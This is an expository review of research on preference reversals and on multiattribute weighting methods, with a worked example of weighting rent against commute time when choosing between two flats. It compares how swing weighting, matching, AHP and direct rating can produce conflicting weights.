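Recent experience can also bring particular considerations to mind. Weber and Johnson describe an experiment in which some shoppers saw a website background of blue sky and clouds, which earlier tests had linked to comfort. These shoppers were more likely than others to choose a comfortable, expensive couch over a cheaper, less comfortable one. But much of the support for the memory account comes from reinterpreting experiments that other researchers ran for other purposes. This shows that the account can explain many findings after the fact, which is easier than predicting them.

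Attention is easier to observe than recall is. Alós-Ferrer, Jaudas and Ritschel (2021), in *Attentional shifts and preference reversals*, tracked the eye movements of 59 students in Cologne. Some priced 120 bets one by one, and the others ranked the same bets in sets of six. The ratio of glances at prizes to glances at probabilities averaged 1.42 for those who priced and 0.73 for those who ranked. Both groups then chose between the bets two at a time, and looked more at probabilities while choosing.

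This fits the idea that asking people for a price draws their attention to money. It is less certain that this attention changes the price, because the researchers varied the question but did not control where people looked. People who looked more at a long shot tended to overprice it more, but the researchers call the effect modest and found no such link for safer bets.

Among students who priced the bets, 47% of choices of the safer bet came with a higher price for the long shot, the usual reversal, and 5% of choices of the long shot came with a higher price for the safer bet. Among students who ranked the bets instead, the corresponding figures were 9% and 46%. Scale compatibility explains why the usual reversal became rare once the answer was no longer in money, but not why the opposite reversal became common. Perhaps probability is even more prominent when people rank than when they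 choose, but this experiment could not test that.

### Vague preferences and random choice

These findings could also arise if people have a single, vague tradeoff rather than a different one for each question. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, trace one version of this idea to MacCrimmon and Smith in 1986. Someone unsure what a bet is worth can name any sum up to the prize without being obviously wrong. In the example above, that allows answers up to $10 for the safer bet and up to $100 for the long shot, so a vague answer can be too high by much more on the long shot.

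Randomness can also make preferences look circular when they are not. In an example from Loomes and Pogrebna, 100 people find the safer bet and the long shot equally good and choose each half the time. Offered a sure sum somewhat above what the bets are worth to them, they still take the long shot 27% of the time, because its value is vaguer, but the safer bet only 7% of the time. The cycle that matches the usual reversal is to prefer the long shot to the sure sum, the sure sum to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the long shot. If each choice is independent, its probability is

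0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5 ≈ 0.126,

while the probability of the opposite cycle is

0.07 × 0.73 × 0.5 ≈ 0.026.

About 13 people would show the first cycle and 3 the second, although nobody's underlying preferences are circular. Randomness might therefore explain even the one-tenth of reversals that Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman attributed to intransitivity.

Loomes and Pogrebna then tested whether randomness could account for the rest. They asked 184 students to choose repeatedly between an 80% chance of £12 and a 25% chance of £50, and between each bet and various sure sums. From these choices they estimated the sure sum at which each student would take each bet half the time. The students also valued each bet directly four times, by moving a slider that always started at zero. The instructions didn't mention buying, selling or price.

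When the researchers inferred values from choices, only 13 students showed a reversal, 12 of them in the usual direction, compared with 118 students when they used the direct valuations, all but one in the usual direction. 85 students typically valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safer bet could pay, yet chose the safer bet all eight times they were offered the two together. Random error around a single set of preferences is very unlikely to produce this pattern.

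The average value of the long shot was £6.55 when inferred from choices and £18.32 when students stated it directly. For the safer bet, the averages were £8.18 and £8.87. Contingent weighting predicts a large rise for the long shot and a small one for the safer bet, but it overestimates the second. Fitting the formula to the long shot's averages gives a ≈ 0.68 and b ≈ 1.38. With those exponents, the formula predicts a rise from £8.65 to £10.21 for the safer bet, a good deal more than the actual rise. This is only a rough check, since averages across people need not follow a formula meant for individuals.

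Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, give randomness a larger role. Their 60 participants valued bets in two ways. In one, they named a sum of money that would be as good as the bet. In the other, they were given a sum of money and a prize, and named the chance of winning the prize that would be as good as the sum. Collins and James then fitted a model of random choice to each person's answers and compared the reversals it predicted with those that occurred.

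| Answer given as | Usual reversal, observed | Usual reversal, predicted | Opposite reversal, observed | Opposite reversal, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 45% | 21% | 3% | 20% |
| Probability | 17% | 23% | 10% | 10% |

Random choice came fairly close to explaining the reversals when people answered in probabilities. When they answered in money, it predicted fewer than half of the usual reversals and far too many of the opposite kind. The title's claim that the two factors "together explain" reversals is therefore slightly overstated, because "response mode" names the difference between money and probability answers without explaining it.

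Answering in probabilities did not make people more rational either. Participants' answers sometimes implied that a bet was worth more than another with the same prize and a better chance of winning. This happened more often when they answered in probabilities than in money, even though they reversed their preferences less often. Two procedures can agree because both lead people to attend to the same attribute, even if neither improves their reasoning.

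*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) proposes that people compare options less precisely when the tradeoffs between them are larger. Two flats that differ by £200 and 20 minutes would be harder to compare than two that differ by £20 and 2 minutes, even if one flat is better by the same overall amount in each pair. The model accounts for preference reversals, context effects and several other anomalies. In the experiments, the measures of complexity predicted how inconsistent people's choices were and how unsure they felt. Changing the complexity could even reverse some familiar patterns, which an explanation based only on units would not predict.

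Pricing a long shot is plausibly a hard comparison of this kind, because a small chance of a large prize is so unlike a sure sum. But difficulty alone does not explain why stated values were nearly three times those implied by choices. One old suggestion is that people start from the prize and adjust downwards too little. Loomes and Pogrebna tested a related model, in which people reach a price by comparing the bet with one sum after another. If people did this, those whose choices implied the highest values for the long shot should also have stated the highest values, but the rank correlation between the two was only 0.17. Yet students' stated values for two different long shots had a correlation of 0.92.

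The students' valuations were fairly consistent, since people who valued one long shot highly also valued another highly. But these valuations were a poor guide to what they would choose. Similarly, a flat-hunter could name reasonable, steady sums for one flat after another, and we could still learn little from them about where they would rather live.

### Do people discover their preferences?

The economist Charles Plott, whose experiments with David Grether had failed to eliminate preference reversals, later argued that experience would remove them. According to his 1996 discovered preference hypothesis, as Kim and Hoffman summarise it in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, people start with "limited awareness about the immediate environment" and the consequences of their acts. They learn what they want and become consistent through practice, repeated choices and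 feedback.

People's tradeoffs could become consistent with practice either because they discover a preference they already had or because they construct one and then stick to it. Different kinds of experience should lead the same person to the same tradeoff if the preference already existed, but may lead to different tradeoffs if the person is constructing it.

The best-known evidence for Plott's view comes from markets. In 1996 Cox and Grether replaced the usual pricing task with markets involving several people, and reversals became less common. But as Collins and James point out, this turned an individual decision into a market one. Traders could become more consistent to avoid losing money, or follow other people's prices when they can see them, without finding out what a bet is worth to them.

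Feedback can also create new inconsistencies. Kim and Hoffman report that when Braga, Humphrey and Starmer played out the bets after each round of decisions, people more often chose the long shot and then priced the safer bet higher. Kim and Hoffman suggest that owners of the long shot became sensitive to seeing it lose. This result is hard to reconcile with Plott's account, because feedback that only revealed an existing preference should not have produced a new kind of reversal.

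Kim and Hoffman gave some people experience with two bets before they decided. The safer bet gave a 35/36 chance of winning $4, and the long shot an 11/36 chance of winning $16, with small losses otherwise. Of the 77 participants, 42 first watched the experimenters play each bet ten times. The usual reversal is to choose the safer bet but set a higher price on the long shot. Among people who chose the safer bet and priced the two differently, 7 of the 26 who had watched did this, compared with 9 of the 16 who had not. The usual reversal was still more common than the opposite one, in which people choose the long shot but price the safer bet higher.

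Those numbers are small, and the prices are odd. People who had watched the bets and chose the safer one asked an average of $5.16 to sell it, though it could never pay more than $4. Some erratic answers at the maximum price of $9.99 may have inflated the average, but Kim and Hoffman found the same general results after excluding the people who gave them. Experience brought the order of the prices closer to the order of the choices, but the prices still didn't make sense.

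Confronting people with an inconsistency is another way to see whether they have a settled preference. Most of the students whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed changed an answer. Students in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment faced the same bets repeatedly in both kinds of task but rarely made their answers consistent on their own. People may need to see their conflicting answers together to revise them, and even then they may be responding to pressure from the interviewer.

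### Practice with hard choices

Hoeffler and Ariely tested which kinds of experience make preferences stable. They needed something nobody had learned to value, so they paid 84 students to listen to unpleasant noises that varied in loudness, length and payment. Before the main task, some students only read descriptions of noises and others also heard them. Two other groups chose between noises and heard the ones they picked. One of these groups had easy choices, because one noise paid more and was otherwise identical, while the other group faced a tradeoff in each choice.

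All the students then made 45 choices between new noises and rated each noise afterwards. Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often a choice contradicted the later ratings. Students who had begun by hearing single noises contradicted themselves in 35% of their first nine choices and 21% of their last nine. Those who had practised on hard choices showed no significant improvement during the task, which Hoeffler and Ariely take as a sign that these students' preferences had already begun to settle. The evidence is not strong, because the planned comparisons of the groups' total contradictions were not statistically significant.

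The result for confidence was clearer. Students who had practised on easy choices expressed stronger preferences than those who had practised on hard ones, although Hoeffler and Ariely judged the easy-choice group's preferences less stable. Easy choices may have led these students to think the subject was simple. Someone looking for a flat could make the same mistake if every flat they had rejected was both more expensive and farther away, because they would never have had to trade price against distance.

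In a second study, 182 students looked at pairs of products such as bicycles and computers. Half chose between the products, and half only read about them. The students who had chosen later gave somewhat narrower ranges for how important each attribute was, but the overall difference was borderline statistically significant. The students were also estimating importance for the average student, so this is weak evidence about their own tradeoffs.

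### Weights that shift to fit a decision

Choosing can also change weights temporarily. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, asked 28 students to imagine looking for a first job. The students rated features of a job and how much weight each dimension should have, then chose between two offers. One had an 18-minute commute and a private office but little holiday. The other had a 35-minute commute and a cubicle but better holidays, and it paid $1,400 a year more.

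Once they had chosen, the students rated the good features of their chosen job as more desirable than before and its bad features as less undesirable. On a scale from 0 to 8, the average weight they gave to the dimensions on which their job was worse fell from 5.7 to 4.6. Someone who took the better-paid job, for example, now thought the commute mattered less. Simon and colleagues emphasise that this shift amplified the students' existing preferences rather than reversing them. They think it makes a close decision easier by increasing the difference in appeal between the options.

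A week later, the ratings of how desirable each feature was had returned to their earlier levels. The weights recovered less clearly, and those that had fallen still averaged 4.75, nearly a point below where they began. "Transience" therefore describes the change in the students' likes and dislikes better than the change in their tradeoffs.

A second experiment with 82 students measured the desirability ratings again within about 15 minutes. The ratings had returned to their earlier levels in three of the four groups, but not among students who had accepted a long commute for a higher salary. Simon and colleagues have no firm explanation but suggest that making such a sacrifice for money may involve more self-conscious thought. They acknowledge that the decisions were imaginary and that the wording of the questions changed slightly after the choice.

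These fading shifts are compatible with Hoeffler and Ariely's stabilising effect. Their students had a lot to learn about the strange noises they heard, and they felt the result of each choice. Participants in Simon's experiments already knew what a commute was and didn't have to make one. Simon and colleagues expect more lasting change when people encounter something new, or when they keep returning to a decision after making it, as someone who rents the far flat may do on the train every morning.

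## How do decision analysts measure tradeoffs, and do their methods agree?

Decision analysts help people make difficult choices by breaking each choice into smaller judgements and combining them with a formula. They can't wait for a person's tradeoffs to settle through experience, because the formula needs a weight for every attribute before it can rank the options. Analysts have several ways of asking for these weights, and in theory all of them should give the same weights for the same person and options.

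### The additive model

The usual formula is an additive value function, in which the value of an option is a weighted sum of its scores on each attribute. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, write it as

v(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ),

where xᵢ is the level of option x on attribute i. The function vᵢ turns that level into a score between 0, for the worst level under consideration, and 1, for the best. The number wᵢ is the attribute's weight, and the weights add up to 1.

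Suppose the flats on the user's list cost 900 to 1,500 euros a month and are 20 to 60 minutes from work. Suppose also that the values are linear, so the first euro saved is worth as much as the last, and likewise for minutes. A rent of r euros then scores (1,500 − r)/600, and a commute of c minutes scores (60 − c)/40.

| Flat | Rent | Rent score | Commute | Commute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, near work | €1,400 | 0.167 | 20 minutes | 1 |
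| B, far away | €1,000 | 0.833 | 50 minutes | 0.25 |

If w is the weight of rent, the weight of the commute is 1 − w, and flat B has the higher value when

0.833w + 0.25(1 − w) > 0.167w + (1 − w).

This simplifies to w > 0.529. To choose between these flats, an assistant only needs to know whether the weight is above 0.529, which favors flat B, or below it, which favors flat A.

A weight w also implies a price for time. A minute is worth (1 − w)/40 and a euro is worth w/600, so the user would pay up to 15(1 − w)/w euros a month for each minute saved on the journey. At a weight of 0.529, that is 400 euros for 30 minutes, which is the difference between flats A and B.

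Adding up scores makes sense only if the attributes don't interact. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2025) gives two conditions. The first, mutual preferential independence, requires that a person's preferences over any group of attributes do not depend on the levels of the rest. Suppose some of the flats had a study where the user could work from home. The user might pay 300 euros a month for a shorter commute from a flat without a study but only 100 from a flat with one, which would break the condition. The second, difference independence, requires that the gap in value between two levels of an attribute, such as rents of 1,500 and 900 euros, stays the same whatever the levels of the others. When these conditions fail, analysts can use other formulas, such as a multiplicative one.

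People's unaided judgements don't always fit the additive pattern. Birnbaum (2021), in *Multiattribute judgment*, asked people whether they would accept a new COVID-19 vaccine, given its price, risks and effectiveness. Their answers ruled out an additive model with constant weights and better fitted a model that gives extra weight to an option's worst attribute. If an hour's commute would spoil any flat for the user, however cheap, an additive formula will misstate what they want. That is a problem even if, as an analyst could argue, the formula is meant to help people choose and not to describe how they judge without help.

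### The questions a person hears

In direct rating, the analyst asks the user to divide 100 points between rent and commuting by importance, without mentioning particular rents or journey times. Suppose the user, who said at the start that the commute mattered more, gives rent 40 points and the commute 60. The weight of rent is then 0.40, and flat A wins.

In swing weighting, the analyst asks the user to imagine being stuck with a flat that costs 1,500 euros and is an hour from work. The analyst then asks whether they would first cut the rent to 900 euros or the commute to 20 minutes. The user picks the rent, which gets 100 points, and the analyst asks how many points cutting the commute deserves. If the user says 70, the weight of rent is 100/170, or 0.588, and flat B ranks first.

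SMART, short for Simple Multiattribute Rating Technique, starts with the less important change. The user ranks the same two changes, the lower-ranked one gets 10 points, and the analyst asks how many the other should get. If the user ranks the rent change first, an answer of 11 gives it a weight of 0.524 and leads to flat A, while an answer of 12 gives it a weight of 0.545 and leads to flat B.

Matching, which analysts call the tradeoff procedure, does not involve points. The analyst describes a flat that costs 1,000 euros and is 50 minutes from work, then asks what rent would make an otherwise identical flat 20 minutes from work equally good. If the user says 1,300 euros, they would pay at most 300 euros to save 30 minutes, so

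w × 300/600 = (1 − w) × 30/40.

This gives rent a weight of 0.60, and flat B scores highest. With more attributes, the analyst repeats the exercise until there are enough equations to solve for all the weights. The calculation also requires the score for each level, which the analyst has to establish separately.

In the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), the analyst asks which of two attributes is more important and by how much, and the user answers in words, such as "slightly", "strongly" or "extremely more important". On the original scale, these stand for ratios of 3, 5 and 9. With several attributes, the analyst asks about every pair and arranges the ratios in a matrix. The matrix's principal eigenvector gives a single set of weights even when the answers don't quite agree. If rent and commute are the only attributes, a user who calls the commute slightly more important than rent gives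 rent a weight of 0.25. On a newer "balanced" scale, "slightly" stands for a ratio of 1.5, and the same answer gives rent a weight of 0.40.

| Method | The user's answer | Weight of rent | Implied price of 30 minutes | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 40 points for rent, 60 for the commute | 0.40 | €675 a month | A |
| AHP, original scale | The commute is slightly more important | 0.25 | €1,350 a month | A |
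| Swing weighting | 100 points for rent, 70 for the commute | 0.588 | €315 a month | B |
| Matching | At most €300 to save 30 minutes | 0.60 | €300 a month | B |

A user who calls the commute "slightly more important" is unlikely to mean that half an hour is worth 1,350 euros a month. The swing and matching questions give similar weights here because both include the rents and journey times at stake. With the other two questions, the user has to imagine them, and someone who pictures a choice between a ten-minute walk and two hours on a train could reasonably put the commute first.

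In conjoint analysis, the user rates or chooses between whole flats, and the analyst works out which weights would best reproduce their answers, so the user never states a weight. *Unlocking Patient Preferences* (2026) describes growing interest in using stated-preference methods, which include conjoint analysis, to quantify what an individual patient would trade off when choosing a treatment. Such estimates come from hypothetical options set out in a table. Fu and Li (2024), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, ask whether those estimates carry over to real settings, where different attributes may catch people's attention.

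### When the range of options changes

Suppose the list gains another flat, an hour from work and costing 2,100 euros. The user would never take it, because it is worse than both A and B in every respect. But it widens the range of rents from 600 euros to 1,200, so each euro changes the rent score by half as much as before. To keep the same price for time, the ratio of the rent weight to the time weight has to double from 1.5 to 3, which raises the rent weight from 0.60 to 0.75. Flat B then still wins, by 0.75 to 0.69. If the user keeps the rent weight at 0.60, adding the flat doubles the implied price of 30 minutes from 300 euros to 600, and flat A wins by 0.75 to 0.65.

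People adjust their weights too little when an attribute's range changes. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* found this with both methods it tested, although the shortfall was smaller for a regression method than for direct ratios. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) tested three other methods in two experiments. Direct ratings of importance did not change with the range. Swing and tradeoff weights did, but by less than the theory requires.

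Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, quantifies these results with an index that is 0 when people make no adjustment and 1 when they make all of it. The index was 0.12 for Fischer's direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for tradeoff weights. In the flat example, B stays ahead as long as the ratio between the weights rises by at least half of the required increase, from 1.5 to 2.25. If the index is roughly the share of the adjustment that people make, a user answering swing or tradeoff questions would still end up with flat B, but one giving direct ratings would switch to flat A.

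Partial adjustment is not always enough. In one of Monat's examples, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and then compares cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the price scale runs only from the cheapest car to the most expensive, a $200 difference carries that full weight. The cheapest car wins, even though the most expensive is better on fuel economy, performance and style. With the weights Monat calculates for an index of 0.62, the cheapest car still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94.

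One reason may be that people already have their own ranges in mind. Monat reports that Beattie and Baron found no sensitivity to range in five of six experiments. The exception used invented scales of leadership and interpersonal skill, which participants couldn't relate to anything they knew. People who have rented before have some idea of what a high rent is, and may think of that regardless of the rents on the list.

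Monat proposes fixing the scale instead of asking people to adjust. The user would name a rent they consider terrible and one they consider excellent, and the analyst would score every flat between those two points. Adding a flat at 2,100 euros would then change nothing. Monat tried this with 42 students and staff, who compared three cars with nearly equal prices. With fixed scales, the Saturn ranked above the Cavalier for every participant. With swing weights, the Cavalier ranked higher for 14% of them.

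Monat counts those as errors, but a thrifty buyer might reasonably prefer the Cavalier, since the Saturn cost $100 more and offered one extra mile per gallon and one extra point out of ten for style. Fixing the scale also doesn't remove the need to match weights to ranges. The prices that participants considered terrible ran from $22,000 to $60,000. Someone who names $60,000 stretches the scale, so each dollar counts for less, and nothing ensures that they give price a larger weight to compensate.

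### Splitting an attribute in two

The weights also depend on how finely the analyst divides the attributes. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives that the researchers described with three, four, five or six attributes. An objective received more total weight when the researchers described it in more detail. This happened with several weighting methods, though somewhat less with those that derived the weights from judgements of whole options. Weber and colleagues think that spelling out attributes makes them come to mind more easily.

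*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers another explanation, in which people start by giving every attribute the same weight and then adjust too little. Suppose the user would give rent a weight of 0.60 if they adjusted fully, but they move only halfway there. With two attributes, they start at 0.50 and stop at 0.55, which leads to flat B. If the assistant tries to be thorough and lists time on the train and time on foot separately, they start at 0.33 and stop at 0.47, which leads to flat A.

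The paper uses its model to estimate and correct the bias. But this correction makes sense only if the person's answers come from a settled set of weights.

### Do the methods agree?

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen compared five methods in an internet experiment with 407 people, most of them students. Each participant named three jobs relevant to their own situation and chose two to five attributes to judge them by. Participants then weighted the attributes by direct rating, SMART, swing weighting, tradeoff matching and a version of AHP, in random order. The same job came first under all five methods for 69% of participants, and the full ranking was the same for 56%.

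This is less agreement than it may seem. For nearly a third of the participants, the choice of method could have changed which job ranked first, even though there were only three jobs to rank. Some of the agreement probably came from jobs that were better on almost everything and would win with any weights. Participants also answered all the questions in one sitting, so they could reuse their earlier numbers. On the other hand, the matching questions were unusually awkward, because participants had to imagine adjusting attributes that have no natural units, such as job security.

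Participants rated how well each method's scores reflected their opinions, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. The averages all fell between 2.4 and 2.8, so the ratings did not clearly favor any one method.

The methods differed more in the weights themselves. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen compared how many times more weight people gave to their most important attribute than to the next one.

| Method | Average ratio of the top weight to the second |
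|---|---|
| AHP, original scale | 3.8 to 3.9 |
| AHP, balanced scale | 2.2 to 2.4 |
| SMART | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Direct rating | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Tradeoff matching | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| Swing weighting | 1.2 to 1.5 |

One explanation is that people choose from a small set of convenient numbers. In swing weighting, 62% of participants used only multiples of ten, and in SMART 44% did. Most stayed between 10 and 100, although the methods allowed other numbers. In AHP, people used each phrase about as often when "slightly" stood for 3 as when it stood for 1.5, so they seem to have answered with the words and paid little attention to the numbers behind them.

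This kind of rounding could decide which flat is chosen in the example. In swing weighting, if rent gets 100 points, giving the commute 90 makes the weight of rent 0.526 and leads to flat A, while giving the commute 80 makes it 0.556 and leads to flat B. In SMART, someone who uses only multiples of ten must choose between 10 and 20 points for rent, which gives it a weight of either 0.50 or 0.67.

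Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen suggest that people may use the numbers mainly to rank the attributes. They also calculated weights from each person's ranking alone, ignoring how much more important one attribute was than another. The top job under these weights was the same as under each of direct rating, SMART, swing weighting and tradeoff matching for 76% to 78% of participants. Those four methods agreed with one another on the top job for 80% to 86% of participants, so the numbers added only a little to the ranking.

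Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen conclude that practitioners can use whichever method they like, preferably more than one. That goes too far for direct rating, because they told people the best and worst levels of each attribute, and someone asked only how important rent is doesn't get that information. Fischer's results suggest that this difference matters. He also found that the most important attribute got more weight from tradeoff questions than from direct ratings or swing weighting, but Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen did not.

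An earlier study, *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, found wider disagreement. It had 200 people weight the attributes of possible nuclear waste sites in the United States. They used ratio judgements, swing weighting, tradeoff matching and pricing out (naming a sum of money for each improvement). The ratio and swing methods were internally consistent and agreed fairly well with each other. Tradeoff matching was the least consistent. Pricing out gave weights unlike those from the other methods, but its weights were the closest to those that Department of Energy managers had given.

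The study treats agreement with the managers as external validity and questions the usefulness of the ratio and swing methods on that basis. For a public decision, it makes some sense to compare laypeople's weights with those of the officials responsible. But the managers' weights also came from an elicitation, and nobody's weights can serve as a standard for a person choosing their own flat. The more useful lesson is that the methods that gave the most internally consistent answers did poorly when compared with the managers' weights. The study recommends using tradeoff matching alongside pricing out, with an analyst who helps people work through their inconsistencies.

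### Starting points

The flat example assumes that values are linear, but an analyst would normally check. A common technique is midvalue splitting, in which the analyst looks for the rent r at which a drop from 1,500 euros to r is worth as much to the user as a drop from r to 900. If the user's values are linear, r is 1,200. The analyst usually begins by proposing a figure, and people may adjust too little from it, an effect called anchoring.

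Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei tested this in 2025 with 320 people in six European countries, who imagined choosing between flats that differed in distance from work and in rent, which ran from 700 to 1,500 euros. Some participants considered midpoints of 860 and 1,020 euros, and others 1,340 and 1,180, before giving their own. The researchers also tried two remedies, suggesting no figure or suggesting one from each end of the range. The table shows the average midpoint as a percentage of the distance from the bottom of the range to the top.

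| Figures suggested | Rent | Commuting distance |
|---|---|---|
| Two low | 42% | 40% |
| None | 43% | 41% |
| Low, then high | 45% | 39% |
| High, then low | 46% | 40% |
| Two high | 49% | 45% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that both remedies work, suggesting a figure from each end and suggesting none. For rent, the answers of all three remedy groups fell between the two extremes, as the researchers had predicted. For distance, people who heard a figure from each end gave midpoints no higher than people who heard two low figures. People who heard only low figures answered almost exactly like people who heard none, so most of the bias seems to have come from the high figures. Suggesting no figure is simpler and, on these results, works about as well.

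In the flat example, an error of this size would hardly matter. Moving the midpoint by 42 euros, which is seven percent of the 600-euro range, in either direction raises the weight at which flat B wins from 0.529 to 0.532, assuming straight lines between the points. The difference between a direct rating and a swing weight is many times larger. The difficulty of the task may be a bigger problem. The researchers excluded 84 of the 404 people who finished the questionnaire because they gave midpoints outside the range or the same midpoint three times.

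In tradeoff matching, the weights can also depend on which attribute people adjust. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026), 336 people weighted rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops using two methods. In the first, they adjusted their most important attribute to match a full improvement in each of the others. In the second, they adjusted each of the more important attributes to match a full improvement in their least important one. The most important attribute had an average weight of 0.592 with the first method and 0.553 with the second, while the middle attribute had 0.272 and 0.331. When the researchers ranked simulated flats using each set of weights, the average rank correlation was 0.69, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

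The researchers attribute this to anchoring, because people started from an attribute's worst level and may not have moved far enough. Scale compatibility predicts the same pattern, because it would increase the weight of whichever attribute people adjust, whether the top or the middle one. *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task* (2001) studied people expressing preferences on someone else's behalf. It likewise found that in matching they gave far too much weight to the attribute they were filling in, though it found few other biases.

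The user's limit of 300 euros may therefore overstate the weight of rent. An assistant could check by asking how much longer a commute the user would accept to save 400 euros a month. An answer of 25 minutes would give rent a weight of 0.484 and favor flat A. *Cognitive Biases and Mitigation Strategies within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, 2026) describes bi-matching, in which people adjust both attributes at once so that the answer isn't expressed in only one of them.

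Sun and colleagues recommend using the weights that best fit both sets of matching answers. For the top and middle attributes, these combined weights fell between the other two sets of weights, which they take as evidence of less bias. But a compromise between two conflicting answers will tend to fall between them, whichever was closer to what the person wanted.

People may still decide better with a method than without one. Sun also studied status quo bias, the tendency to favour an option because one already has it. The bias affected people's weights, but working through the method's separate steps significantly reduced its effect on the final decision.

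### What a consistency check can establish

With n attributes, n − 1 well-chosen answers are enough to calculate the weights, so the analyst has to ask more questions to check for consistency. One participant in the 2026 study said that cutting the commute from 15 to 5 kilometres was worth as much as cutting the rent from 1,500 to 1,000 euros, and that moving from 500 to 100 metres from the shops was worth as much as cutting the rent from 1,500 to 1,200. Together with the person's scores for those rents, these answers imply that the weight of the shops is 0.6 times that of the commute. But when the person compared the shops directly with the commute, the answer implied a ratio of only 0.5.

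A check like this can show that no single set of weights fits all the answers, and it can catch misunderstandings. In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment, 35 of the 373 people who answered the tradeoff questions gave at least one answer that implied an attribute had no weight. For example, someone might say that a job with the highest salary and the worst prospects is no better than one with the lowest salary and the same prospects. An analyst who spots this can ask whether the person really doesn't care about salary.

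It is harder to tell why a check has failed. In the flat example, a single matching answer sets the only ratio, so the assistant would need a second answer to check it. It could ask what the user would pay to cut the commute from 60 minutes to 40. At 10 euros a minute, the answer should be 200 euros. If the user says 260, they may have made a mistake, or the first minutes off a long commute may be worth more to them than later ones. In the second case, the answers are consistent and the assumption of linear values is wrong.

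The failure could also lie in the independence conditions. Sun and colleagues tested these by repeating their matching questions with the remaining attribute at its best level instead of its worst, and asking whether the two options were still equally good. If a user's answers change when the flat has a study, that user needs a different formula, and asking them to correct their numbers would only hide the problem.

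A person can pass a consistency check without revealing much about their tradeoffs. Of the same 373 people, 36 were perfectly consistent, and all 36 had treated their attributes as equally important. They may have believed this, but it is also the easiest way to avoid contradicting oneself. On a scale from 0 to 1, inconsistency averaged 0.15 among people with three attributes and 0.29 among those with five, so someone who thinks more about the decision and adds attributes is likely to look less consistent.

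Consistency within one procedure also doesn't show that another procedure would give the same result. In midvalue splitting, people first give the midpoint of the range and then the midpoint of each half. The analyst checks whether the step from the lower point to the middle one is worth the same as the step from the middle one to the upper. But the two later points depend on the first, so an anchor that shifts the first will tend to shift them all. A user might settle on a midpoint of 1,230 euros after hearing a suggestion of 1,300, but on 1,180 after hearing 1,000. In either case, the user could then give two more points that pass the check.

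## When a person's answers conflict, which one counts?

Two answers can each pass a consistency check and still lead the person to choose different flats. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, illustrate this with an experiment on coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. The median was $7.12 among students who were given the mug first and then said at which prices they would sell it back. The difference is hard to defend, because both groups were deciding whether to go home with a mug or with money, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 was too high or $3.12 too low.

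An assistant is in the same position when one of the user's answers favours the near flat and another favours the far one. It can't act on both, and it needs a reason to set either one aside.

### Removing the mistakes

One proposal is that the person has a true preference and at least one of the answers doesn't match it. Hausman calls the attempt to recover this true preference "preference purification". Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging people towards better choices, consider a decision bad if the person would have decided differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

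The proposal works well when everyone can agree on what the mistake is. In some energy markets, suppliers sell the same product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that this can reasonably be called an error. Similarly, if a website lists flat A at €1,450 and the landlord offers it directly at €1,400, the assistant can choose the lower rent without asking how the user forms preferences.

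In harder cases, someone has to estimate the error and subtract it. Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed a way to do this for professionals such as a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The physician has only the patient's conflicting answers to a survey about hypothetical treatments. The method first fits a model in which people distort probabilities and give extra weight to losses. It then replaces the distorted probabilities with the real ones, removes the extra weight on losses, and selects the treatment with the highest expected utility.

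Calling one of the conflicting answers biased requires a theory of what an unbiased answer would be. Expected utility theory provides one for probabilities, since under it a 1% chance should be weighted as 1%. No comparable theory specifies how much a minute on a train should count against a euro of rent. The contingent weighting model, for example, has one exponent for choices and another for prices, but gives no basis for treating either as correct.

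Even with probabilities, conflicting answers are not obviously an error. Leonard Savage, who set out axioms for expected utility theory, found that his own preferences violated them. He preferred a sure $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Savage noticed that both choices came down to whether he would give up a sure $500,000 for 10 chances in 11 of $2.5 million. He would not, so he reversed his second preference and felt that he had corrected an error.

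Infante and colleagues don't object to this, but they point out that Savage had added a third answer and trusted it more than the other two. If he had reflected differently, he might have revised the first preference instead. The same is true when an assistant settles a conflict between two answers by asking a third question.

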